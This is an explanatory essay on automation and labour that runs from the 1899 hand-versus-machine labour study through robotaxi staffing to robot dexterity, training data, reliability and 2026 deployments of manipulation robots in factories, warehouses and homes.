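Weaving is only one industry, and its machines were unusually easy to count. In 1894 Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll D. Wright, to study how machinery was affecting labour in general. Wright's agents spent years comparing workshops that made a product by traditional methods with factories that made the same product by machine, listing every task and the time it took. The results, published in 1899 as *Hand and Machine Labor*, were so complicated that Wright thought nobody could add them up.

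Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, compared hand and machine production using digitised data on 610 matched pairs of manufacturers. On average, machine production took about a seventh as long as hand production. Yet only about 48 percent of the tasks in machine production used steam or water power. People did the rest with hand tools or by eye.

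A third of the tasks in machine production had no equivalent in the workshop. Engineers and firemen who ran the steam engines did about 15 percent of these new tasks. Another 20 percent or so involved supervising the work and inspecting, finishing or packing the product. An artisan who made the whole article was responsible for its quality, but the typical factory worker did a single task, so somebody else had to check the result.

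A shoemaker performed 72 tasks to make a pair of men's laced shoes, while a factory divided the work into 173 tasks, 80 of which used steam power. Choosing the leather was one task for the shoemaker and eight for the factory, because the parts of a factory-made shoe came from different hides and workers had to match them. The shoemaker spent 54 minutes carving a wooden form for each customer's feet. The factory bought standard forms from a supplier and used them for thousands of pairs.

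That last saving is overstated, because the supplier's workers also spent time on the forms and the study counted only labour within the establishment. It also left out the labour of building the machines, so the sevenfold average is a better measure of what happened inside factories than of the labour saved in the whole economy. The pairs were not a random sample, and the agents scaled up the workshops' figures to match factory quantities.

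A long list of new tasks also doesn't mean many new jobs. New tasks, such as supervision and engine-tending, took up 16 percent of the time in machine production, while the hand tasks that disappeared had taken up 3 percent of the time in hand production. Atack and colleagues conclude that the new tasks raised the demand for labour on balance, but the 16 percent is a share of a much smaller total. If making a batch by hand took 100 hours, making it by machine took about 14. The new tasks accounted for roughly two of those hours, so per unit of output they added less work than the three hours the abandoned tasks had taken. Factories employed more people because they sold far more goods, as the weaving mills did.

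The division of labour may have saved more time than powered machinery. In a follow-up, *‘Mechanization Takes Command’*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2020) compared only the work that hand and machine production had in common, on which machine production saved 85 percent of the time. The effect of power is hard to isolate because factories tended to put engines where they would help most, so they used the verbs in the task descriptions to identify which tasks could be mechanised. Engineers of the 1890s knew how to mechanise drilling or dipping, but not fitting or inspecting, which depended on touch or judgement. Using this difference, they attributed about a third of the saving to powered machinery. Simpler methods put the share between 20 and 28 percent. Counting the tasks that machines have taken over can therefore give a poor estimate of how much labour a process still needs, since reorganising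 the remaining tasks can save as much again.

### Robotaxis in 2026

A robotaxi is a taxi that runs with nobody at the wheel. The International Energy Agency counted about 8,000 in commercial service worldwide at the end of 2025 (Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). The car does the driving, but taxi drivers also do many other tasks. In *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023) used rides, interviews with 13 experts and earlier studies of taxi drivers to work out who does those tasks.

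| Work | Ordinary taxi | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | The car |
| Cleaning, refuelling or charging | Driver | Service technician |
| Dealing with accidents | Driver | Field support agent |
| Answering riders' questions | Driver | App and remote assistant |
| Helping disabled riders, settling quarrels | Driver | Nobody, in most services |
| Advising the car from a distance | Nobody | Remote assistant |
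| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic, with extra work on sensors |

The pattern resembles that of the shoe factory. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026), in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, find that automation split some of the driver's tasks among several roles, merged others into one role, and added roles to support the machine.

**Remote assistance** is the role with the best staffing figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company, the leading American operator, had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. The agents don't watch the cars continuously but respond when a car requests help with an ambiguous situation. An agent looks at the scene and gives advice, which the car can accept or reject.

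Waymo needs about 300 people working 40 hours a week to keep 70 remote agent posts filled day and night, or roughly one remote employee for every ten cars. A taxi with human drivers would need more than four of them to stay on the road around the clock. Waymo's cars were giving over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took less than two minutes of an agent's paid time on average.

These figures don't measure how often the cars need help. If the agents were busy for their entire shifts, the cars would get about 11 seconds of help per mile, but the agents must spend some of that time waiting for requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven American companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Waymo could manage with far fewer agents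 or already has close to the minimum it needs.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an older calculation by Goodall, who assumed that a car needs help once in 397 hours, for five minutes. By the formula, one operator could look after 4,765 cars, over a hundred times Waymo's ratio. Goodall estimated that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all the driving in the United States. The 397 hours came from how often Waymo's test cars gave up control in California in 2018, which is probably a poor guide to how often a driverless car needs remote help. Agents held in reserve may account for the rest of the difference.

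A fleet needs some operators in reserve because many robotaxis can need help at once. A flood or a road closure can stop every car in a district, whereas a broken thread on one loom doesn't affect the next. The same paper considers 147,000 vehicles needing help at once, far more than Goodall's 19,072 operators could handle. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models a taxi fleet whose requests come in clusters. With the largest clusters it considers, a fleet needs about 1,000 cars before remote support is guaranteed to require no more than one person per car. Fleets with smaller clusters do much better.

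An operator can't freely cut handling time either. An agent who answers in two seconds can look after more cars than one who takes ten, but may make more mistakes. The senator's report describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

**Charging and cleaning.** Remote assistance is desk work, and about half of Waymo's remote staff work outside the United States, but somebody has to be beside the car to plug it in or clean it. Waymo's February statement gives no staffing figures for this work, so the formula needs assumed ones. If each car visits a depot every 12 hours and a technician spends 15 minutes on it, one technician could serve 48 cars, about as many as a remote agent does. Together, the two roles would take one person on duty for about every 23 cars. If the software improved until no car needed remote help,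 the fleet would still need one technician on duty for every 48 cars.

Some visits may take longer than fifteen minutes. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviews a Waymo depot worker who has found human faeces, and worse, in the back seat. King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, points out that there is no driver in the car to deter passengers from behaving badly. Drivers did this just by being there, so a list of their tasks would not include it, and without it depot workers have more to clean. Some companies hope to automate the routine part of the depot's work, though the interior is harder to automate. One of the experts Kaplan and colleagues interviewed described cars that would drive themselves to a charger or through a car wash every night.

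**Roadside help.** A car that has crashed or can't move needs someone to go to it. Such cases may be rare, but the handling time includes the journey, and an agent in Phoenix can't go to a car in Tampa. Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Keeping one person on call in each at all hours would take about 55 employees, even if nothing ever went wrong. Roadside help therefore costs more per car for a small fleet than for a large one in the same city.

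Staffing also depends on how long the operator chooses to let a stranded passenger wait. A cost model from the French transport directorate, DGITM (2025), calculates the number of remote and field staff from how often the vehicles fail and the level of service the operator promises. Some of the work falls on people the operator doesn't pay. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Los Angeles firefighters opening a robotaxi's door to check on a sleeping passenger, whom a taxi driver would have woken.

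The most complete estimate for a whole fleet comes from *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024), which compares the frontline staff of a robotaxi service with those of a traditional taxi company. Switching to robotaxis would remove between 57 and 76 percent of the frontline jobs. The remaining 24 to 43 percent is far more than one would expect from a ratio of 43 cars per remote agent. The estimate is a model based on the services of a few years ago, so larger and more reliable fleets may now need fewer people.

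Costs in the model are very sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number is low. Going from 5 cars per worker to 10 saves a tenth of a worker per car, while going from 43 to 86 saves about a hundredth. After that, an operator has more to gain from reducing the miles its cars drive empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave a record 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but nearly half of the miles it drove there had no passenger. Cars still need charging and occasional help on those miles, so the labour per paid mile is almost twice the labour per mile driven.

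Better driving software can reduce crashes and requests for remote help. It does little to reduce the need for technicians who charge and clean the vehicles, because automating that work depends on how well machines can handle objects.

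## Why handling objects is hard for robots

Robotaxi depots still need people because charging and cleaning a car involve handling things, as does most manual labour. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for homes, factories and warehouses, traces work on the problem back to 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT got a computer-controlled arm to pick up and stack blocks. Cloth is harder to handle than blocks because it changes shape. Moving one piece of cloth from a stack to a table illustrates most of what can go wrong.

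### One T-shirt

In a 2026 competition, robots had to take a single T-shirt from a stack, lay it on a printing pallet (the board that holds a shirt during printing), line up the collar and smooth the fabric. *TCAM for Autonomous Deformable Manipulation* (Shen, He et al., 2026) describes the winning system, which had two arms and a control program trained on human demonstrations.

The robot first has to work out where the cloth is and what shape it is in. Six numbers are enough to give the position and orientation of a rigid box. *Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026) represents a cloth 38 centimetres square by 64 points, which takes 192 numbers, and cameras can't see the points under a fold. The program measures the visible cloth and, if it is much shorter than the known length, treats the missing length as hidden. To simplify this, it assumes that the cloth folds evenly across its width, which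 a crumpled shirt does not. Shen's team had to put a patterned tablecloth under white shirts because the shirts barely showed up on a white table.

Next, the gripper must grip exactly one shirt. When it drags the top layer sideways, the second layer comes too if it slides more easily over the third layer than against the first. *Learning thin deformable object manipulation with a multi-sensory integrated soft hand* (2024) identifies this as a common reason for picking up several layers at once. Small errors in the gripper's height can have the same result. In *Learning to Singulate Layers of Cloth using Tactile Feedback* (2022), Tirumala, Weng and colleagues put a magnetic touch sensor on one fingertip and trained a program to detect how many layers the gripper held, from zero to three. If the count was wrong, the robot let go, adjusted the gripper's height and tried again, up to ten times.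 This worked better than gripping without touch sensing, and better on unfamiliar cloth than counting layers in camera images.

The competition team used a special gripper instead. A strip of Velcro on its side flipped up the edge of the top shirt, and hard fingertips then pinched that edge while cameras on the wrists gave a close-up view. Other engineers have separated layers with rollers, tiny needles or electrical attraction, but *A gripper for flap separation and opening of sealed bags* (2026) notes that they have demonstrated several of these designs only on certain fabrics.

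On the way to the pallet, the shirt could slip out of the gripper, drag on the pallet's rough wooden edges or catch on screws underneath. The team angled the fingertips inwards, taped the edges and covered the screws. Letting go at slightly the wrong moment could also wrinkle the shirt. The robot then had to straighten and smooth it, and sometimes it made a shirt worse by adjusting it when it was already good enough.

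In the final, the system loaded 25 shirts, 22 of them smooth enough to print on, and took about 23 seconds per attempt. Nobody steered the arms, but the team watched and stopped any attempt that was clearly failing. Shen and colleagues don't give the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated from these figures.

Even with a suitable gripper, a robot has to predict how cloth will move. In *LaGarNet*, Kadi, Oyekan and Terzić (2026) studied a single arm that flattens a crumpled garment by picking it up at one point and putting it down at another. People choosing the points for the same arm could flatten every type of garment well within 20 moves. Their program managed this in 77 percent of simulated trials with long-sleeved garments. The arm was evidently good enough, but the program was worse than people at predicting how the fabric would fold.

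### Touch and hands

The people directing that arm couldn't feel the cloth, so flattening a garment does not seem to require touch, though many other tasks do. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. A human hand has around 17,000 receptors for light touch, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some pick up the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it.

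Most robot hands have far less sensation and far fewer moving parts than human hands. The most common type is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s, and suction cups are also widespread. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. Research hands have become much more capable. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot whose hands each have 22 independent movements to separate one card from a deck and to transfer liquid with a syringe. These were short laboratory trials, so they don't show whether such hands would survive years of shift work.

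### Materials, surroundings and people

No simple gripper suits every object. In the bin-picking trials of *Non-Markov Policies to Reduce Sequential Failures in Robot Bin Picking* (2020), suction grippers failed most often on uneven surfaces, and jaw grippers failed most often for lack of friction. When parts are tangled, a robot reaching for one may lift several. A warehouse with varied goods therefore needs several kinds of gripper, or people to handle whatever the robot can't, as at Amazon's stowing stations.

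*Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation* (Ryu, Ahn and Cho, 2026) divides handling into five abilities: finding a secure grip, placing the fingers accurately, acting at the right moment, sensing force and recovering from a failed step. Lifting a box off a shelf takes one of these, while folding clothes or plugging in a connector takes all five. All three authors work for a robotics company, but their list fits the T-shirt task well.

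A robot that has learned a task in one setting may fail in another. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) cites evaluations in which performance dropped by 20 to 70 percent when the objects, layout or camera angle changed. In the paper's own tests, robots narrowly missed objects, let go too early or drifted off course. Drift happens because a small error puts the robot in a position that its training examples didn't cover, where it is likely to make a larger error. The models tested dated from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may perform better.

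Robots that work near people must also avoid injuring them. A heavy arm at full speed can injure someone, so factories usually fence it off, or slow or stop it when a person approaches. Slowing the arm makes its cost harder to justify. A walking robot can fall on somebody, and doubling its height while keeping its proportions makes it eight times as heavy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot while it is walking.

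*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assesses 324 robot foundation models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, reaction time and the cost of integration. A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on varied robot, video and language data, which engineers then adapt to particular robots and tasks. Even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. The researchers used a language model to make the judgements and validated them against experts' opinions.

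### Where training data comes from

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate that language models have 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text to learn from. Robots have no comparable stock of data. The roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the difference a "100,000-year data gap" because a person would need about that long to read or view the material used to train a large model (*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, 2025). The largest set of robot data reported at the time covered about one year. Developers have three main ways to produce more robot data.

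**Teleoperation** means that a person moves a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. From these recordings, a model learns to predict how the operator would move the robot next. The recordings contain only movements the robot can make, but each hour of them requires a robot and an operator. Zhang and colleagues mention a project that collected 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots in 17 months, or about 20 per robot per day. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so the recordings are less useful for delicate work.

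Simulation is much cheaper, and Goldberg says it works well for robots that walk or fly. Handling objects depends on friction and tiny changes of shape, which are very hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Still, Kadi and colleagues trained their garment program entirely in simulation, and without further training it spread real clothes to 90 percent of their full area on average. That task may suit simulation unusually well, because the cloth comes to rest between moves and only its final position matters.

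**Human video** is the most plentiful source. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's figure, but recovering exact finger movements from flat images is difficult. Companies now pay people to wear cameras and hand trackers while they work. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports that the company has collected a million hours of these recordings, or about 114 years, and released a tenth of them. The recordings show where the hands went, but not the forces involved or what the fingers felt. They are also expensive to process. An industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) said an hour of footage costs 500 to 700 yuan to process, compared with about 100 yuan to film.

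### Whether more data will be enough

Brooks argues that companies training robots on video alone are collecting the wrong data. Neural networks learned to handle speech and images partly because engineers had already spent decades learning how to record and transmit the information that hearing and sight depend on. Nobody has done this for touch. If video lacks the information that guides a hand, more video won't supply it.

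Goldberg is more optimistic. He expects models trained on enough data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but he doubts that the data will accumulate quickly. Until then, he recommends combining learning with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of geometry and motion, to make robots reliable enough to sell. Those robots would collect data as they worked. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages.

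Several developers report that more data already brings steady gains. The robotics company Generalist announced in *GEN-0* (2025) that it had 270,000 hours of recordings and that robotics was "no longer limited by data". It found that prediction error followed a power law:

L(D) = (Dc/D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of training data, and Dc and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The error falls as D grows, but halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, or about a thousand times as much if α is 0.1.

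By April 2026, Generalist had half a million hours of data, mostly from people wearing low-cost recording devices. Its next model, *GEN-1*, succeeded 99 percent of the time on three tasks (folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners), while its predecessor had averaged 64 percent. Each task needed only about an hour of robot data. Generalist says the model did not reach 99 percent on some other tasks.

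Zheng and colleagues also found that their robot improved steadily as they increased the training video of people from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Their best results still required 4 hours of robot data matched to 50 hours of people doing the same tasks, followed by 20 to 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each final task. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), the success rate on real robots was still rising at 7,831 hours of video.

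A more controlled experiment gives both sides some support. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. The error in predicting where a real robot's wrist should move fell by 20 percent for one type of model and 19 percent for the other, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not fall consistently. In simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 38 to 44 percent for one type and from 40 to 45 percent for the other. Yuan and colleagues suggest that differences between human and robot hands, and mistakes in tracking human hands, limit what models can learn from finger data.

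These results fit Brooks's argument fairly well, since video worked better for teaching large movements than fine ones. But his forecast that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity looks too strong as a claim about learned handling in general. Zheng and colleagues' robot learned two delicate tasks, separating cards and working with a syringe, using cameras and no touch sensors. Brooks was also arguing about ordinary video, while Generalist's devices record people at work more closely. A good test would be a task where the camera can't see the contact, such as finding keys at the bottom of a bag.

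Goldberg's estimate of 100,000 years assumed that collection would continue at about a year of data per year, but by late 2025 Generalist was adding more than a year of data each week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years' worth would still take about 1,700 years. However, nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models did, and the GEN-1 results suggest they need far less for simple tasks.

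### The arithmetic of reliability

A robot that rarely fails at a single step can still often fail at a job with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, the chance of completing a 50-step job without a failure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent.

Frequent short tasks have a similar problem. Suppose a robot averages 400 picks an hour, including stoppages, and a worker needs three minutes to sort out each failure. If 99 percent of picks succeed, the robot fails four times an hour, which takes up 12 minutes, or a fifth of the worker's time.

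| Success per step or pick | Chance of completing 50 steps | Failures per hour at 400 picks | Share of a worker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 4 | 20% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.4 | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 0.04 | 0.2% |

Five robots at 99 percent would therefore keep one person fully occupied. At the packing station in the earlier example, a fifth of a worker on each of three shifts would cost $27,000 a year, three times the gain from the faster arm. At 99.9 percent, the cost would fall to $2,700 and the station would be profitable.

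Recovering from mistakes can matter as much as precision. If a robot notices every failed step and a second try also works 99 percent of the time, one step in 10,000 fails twice, and the 50-step job succeeds 99.5 percent of the time. This assumes that the first failure did no lasting damage, such as breaking a glass, and that its cause is gone. Two shirts that stuck together once may stick together again.

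Some robots probably already succeed more than 99 percent of the time on easy tasks such as packing blocks. The company Generalist shows a robot doing this 1,800 times in a row without help. If the robot had a 99 percent chance of success each time, the chance of such a run would be less than one in 50 million. The company chose which run to show, but that alone could hardly explain a run that long.

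### How factories make handling easier

Factories had reliable robots long before anyone trained a neural network to fold a shirt, because they made each cycle nearly identical to the last. General Motors installed spot-welding robots at its plant in Lordstown, Ohio, in 1969, and car makers later automated most painting as well. Clamps hold the stiff steel panels in place during welding, so the robot doesn't have to locate them, and painting robots spray the car without touching it.

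Final assembly of cars stayed mostly manual. Workers reach into a nearly finished body to fit wiring, hoses, carpets, seats and trim, often while the car is moving along the line. Wiring droops and tangles, workers judge by feel how hard to push each clip, and the parts vary with the options each customer ordered.

Tesla tried to automate much more of this work for its Model 3. It had planned to build 5,000 of the cars a week by the end of 2017, but was making only about 2,000 a week at the end of March 2018. In April its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "excessive automation" had been a mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla removed a complicated conveyor system and added a much less automated assembly line in a large tent. It built 5,000 cars in the last week of June. Problems on the battery lines, as well as in final assembly, had delayed production.

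One of the abandoned machines, which Tesla had built to place soft fibreglass mats on top of battery packs, had the same trouble as the shirt robots. Musk told investors in May 2018 that human hands were far better at picking up pieces of fluff. Engineers then compared cars with and without the mats, found no difference in cabin noise and stopped fitting them, which eliminated the task.

Warehouses simplify handling too. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and suction grippers developed together, making parcels easier for robots to grab. Such changes are worthwhile when a site handles thousands of similar items a day. A cleaner or plumber works in a different place each time and can't redesign the objects there for a robot, because other people chose them. Developers of humanoid robots hope to avoid redesigning workplaces, but their robots would then need something close to human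 dexterity.

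## What robots could do in factories, warehouses and homes by 2026

By 2026, companies were paying for robots that handle objects, mostly in buildings they had arranged around the machines. Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 tasks in *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They left out robots that follow a fixed script, such as welding arms, and looked at how often each of the others succeeded, how fast it worked, what it cost and whether it could cope with new objects and places.

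Of the eleven tasks that involve handling things, only picking up warehouse goods of varying weight and fragility was in regular commercial use in February 2026. Robots could sort parcels, fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom fairly well in tests. They were severely limited at five other tasks, including connecting cables inside a computer case, and had managed only parts of assembling IKEA furniture or cooking a simple meal. The three navigation tasks were further along, and robots were already delivering takeaways and inspecting underwater pipes for customers. Picking up a glass takes more precision than crossing a room, which a robot can do ten centimetres off course without trouble.

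The robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain think this matters less than the robots' difficulty in adapting, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. Compared with a person working an eight-hour shift, a robot at a third of human speed would produce about 83 percent as much per day, but one at a tenth would produce only 25 percent. Slowness matters less in a home, where the owner can go out and leave the robot running.

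### Factories

Aitu, a Chinese company that automates sewing, is testing robots that take single pieces of fabric off a stack and lay them in place for a sewing machine. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports the company's own figures for one type of fabric and one product: the robots separate the pieces successfully 97 percent of the time, and more than 98 percent of the resulting sewing meets quality standards. Xinhua doesn't give the number of trials.

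The robots are also slow. Aitu's chief executive puts the efficiency of humanoids in factories at 20 to 30 percent of a person's, according to the Chinese news report *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (潮新闻, 2026). The reporter watched one humanoid take ten seconds to bring a piece of fabric to the table.

Aitu nevertheless estimates that a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. At a quarter of human speed, a robot running three shifts does as much as 0.75 of a worker, so in 18 months it saves 1.125 years of one worker's pay. The estimate therefore holds only if the robot costs little more than a garment worker earns in a year and runs around the clock almost unattended. In a factory with a single shift, the robot would have to cost a third as much to pay for itself as quickly.

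On a line making car seat belt parts, a worker took about 18 seconds to tap holes in an aluminium part, while a robot called the G2 took as little as 12.9 seconds, according to Xinhua. At that pace the robot would finish 40 percent more parts an hour. But 12.9 seconds is its best time, not its average, and repeating one operation on a stiff metal part is close to what scripted machines have done for decades.

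The G2's maker says that in a separate trial at an electronics manufacturer, the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. A robot that failed on average once in 760 tries would have about a one in twenty chance of such a run. If the count is right, the robot was very reliable at that task, though Xinhua doesn't say what the task was.

Handling flexible cables is harder. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability. Rivière and Denain mention this claim but rate robots' ability to do cable work as severely limited, because the robots in these demonstrations work on sockets that are easy to reach. In one laboratory test, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure but took 27 seconds over each.

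Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) quotes Generalist as saying that GEN-1, which succeeds 99 percent of the time on tasks involving boxes, phones and vacuum cleaners, "crosses into production-level success rates". Whether 99 percent is enough for production depends on the task. A robot that fails once in a hundred tries might need help once a shift if it services vacuum cleaners, but more than twice an hour if it folds a box every 15 seconds.

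Carmakers are mostly trying humanoids on fetching and sorting parts, while people do the final assembly that Tesla failed to automate. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* describes a humanoid at BMW's plant in South Carolina that moves components from containers into trolleys. A BMW logistics executive said in August 2026 that such robots were still slower than people. Mercedes is testing humanoids on similar work, and Hyundai intends to use them to organise parts for its assembly workers. Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) describes a proof of concept in an Audi production laboratory, where robots take parts from bins and arrange them in the order the assembly stations need.

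It isn't clear that this work needs a humanoid. Ben Armstrong, who directs an industrial research centre at MIT, called humanoids a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs. Some trials also look less continuous than advertised. When the 潮新闻 reporter visited the carmaker Zeekr's factory, engineers had taken the humanoids back to the laboratory for adjustment. Other manufacturers turned down requests to visit, usually giving the same reason.

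### Warehouses

Amazon has over a million robots and 1.5 million workers, according to *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026). Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, thinks the number of robots may have reached 1.5 million. Most of these robots only carry things, so their number is a poor measure of how many people they have replaced. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (具身志, 2026), from a Chinese robotics channel, cites an October interview in which the head of Amazon's robotics business said that only a few thousand of the robots were arms that pick up goods or parcels. Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms during 2026.

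The stowing arm has the best published results. Hudson and colleagues had human observers check 100,000 consecutive attempts in a working warehouse.

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% |
| Item not stowed, but still in the gripper for another try | 9.3% |
| Item dropped on the floor | 3.8% |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out of the shelf | 0.8% |
| Item damaged | 0.2% |

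The arm succeeded 91 percent of the time when the shelf already had room and 67 percent when it had to push other items aside. In March 2025 the robots averaged 224 items an hour, and people on the same floor averaged 243. Nine years earlier, the robot that won an Amazon contest handled about 100 items an hour, while a person could handle 400, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). The tasks were not identical, but speed is no longer the main obstacle.

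Mistakes are still a problem. At 224 successful stows an hour, a station drops, damages or misplaces an item about 13 times an hour. If the person who feeds three stations also had to fix these mistakes, they would have one to fix about every minute and a half. Hudson and colleagues accept that a failed attempt wastes only time if the arm keeps hold of the item, and they want to concentrate on the mistakes that a person has to fix. They estimate that using the robots only for the top rows of the shelves would let human stowers work 4.5 percent faster, because nobody would have to climb a stepladder.

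Taking items off the shelves is also difficult. Between January and March 2025, Amazon's Vulcan arm succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9 percent, according to 具身志. It also passed about 19.4 percent of requests to people without trying, because its software couldn't find a way to get the item out. If it attempted all the others, it filled about 73 percent of all requests. Each failure also sends the whole shelf on an extra trip to a person.

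These figures are much lower than Rivière and Denain's for warehouse picking. They put reliability above 99 percent, and possibly at 99.9 percent, based on interviews with roboticists. They also say that Vulcan rarely needs human help. The counts are better evidence than the interviews, although they are more than a year older than Dresser's interview and the arm may have improved since. The estimates from the interviews may also be more accurate for an easier task, such as unloading boxes. Boston Dynamics' Stretch does this for retailers including Gap, apparently faster than a person, once an employee has brought it to the right container.

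Amazon has also dropped a robot within months of announcing it. In October 2025 the company announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*. According to a February 2026 update to the same page, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay but is keeping the underlying technology.

#### Humanoids in warehouses

Humanoids have begun doing paid work in warehouses, mostly moving containers. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026) reports that Agility's Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract. GXO also plans to rent up to 1,000 humanoids from another maker, Apptronik, over four years, but Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) says this depends on successful trials. A paid contract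 shows that a customer wants the robots, but not that they cost less than human workers.

Sorting parcels takes more skill, because the robot has to turn each parcel so that a scanner can read its label. Figure, an American company, published an unedited hour of video of a humanoid doing this with about 95 percent accuracy. Rivière and Denain judged it roughly four times slower than an average worker. By June 2026, the Chinese company 星动纪元 said that its humanoid in Guangzhou had passed 85 percent of a worker's efficiency and could handle up to 1,200 parcels an hour. The apparent gain in speed is uncertain, because outsiders estimated the first speed by timing a video and the second is a manufacturer's claim about its own product.

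#### Throughput over hundreds of runs

*Introducing PhAIL* describes a test that measures robots and people on the same task. In early 2026, the test's organisers had four models control the same robot arm, which moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one tote to another. Each model did hundreds of runs, and the operators didn't know which model was running.

| | Items per hour | Share of items moved in the time allowed | Time between failures or calls for help |
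|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person steering the robot | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 min |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 min |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 min |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 min |

The best model worked at 5 percent of human speed, while a person steering the same arm reached 25 percent. The arm and its remote controls therefore slowed the work by a factor of four, and the model slowed it by another factor of five. Better software alone could have made this robot as fast as a person only if it steered the arm better than people do.

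By the formula for machines per worker, these models were far from saving labour. If each call for help took 30 seconds, one attendant could look after (4 + 0.5)/0.5 = 9 robots. Together they would move at most 576 items an hour, less than half of what the attendant could move by hand. Matching one person would take 21 robots, which would leave the attendant only 12 seconds for each call.

The models did best with spoons, for which they had 340 minutes of training recordings, and worse with scissors and batteries, for which they had less than half as much. The organisers attribute this to the amount of training data, but with only four kinds of object tested, the reason could equally be that spoons are easier to grip. Small changes in the set-up also mattered. GR00T completed 22 percentage points less of the task when one tote blocked the camera's view of the other. The organisers trained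 all four publicly available models themselves, so a developer tuning its own model for one warehouse could probably do better.

### Homes

In September 2026 Figure published the largest test so far of humanoids in unfamiliar homes. It rented 30 houses in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested whether robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, could tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials. *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (爱范儿, 2026) gives the count as 237 of 420 and says the evaluation was blind.

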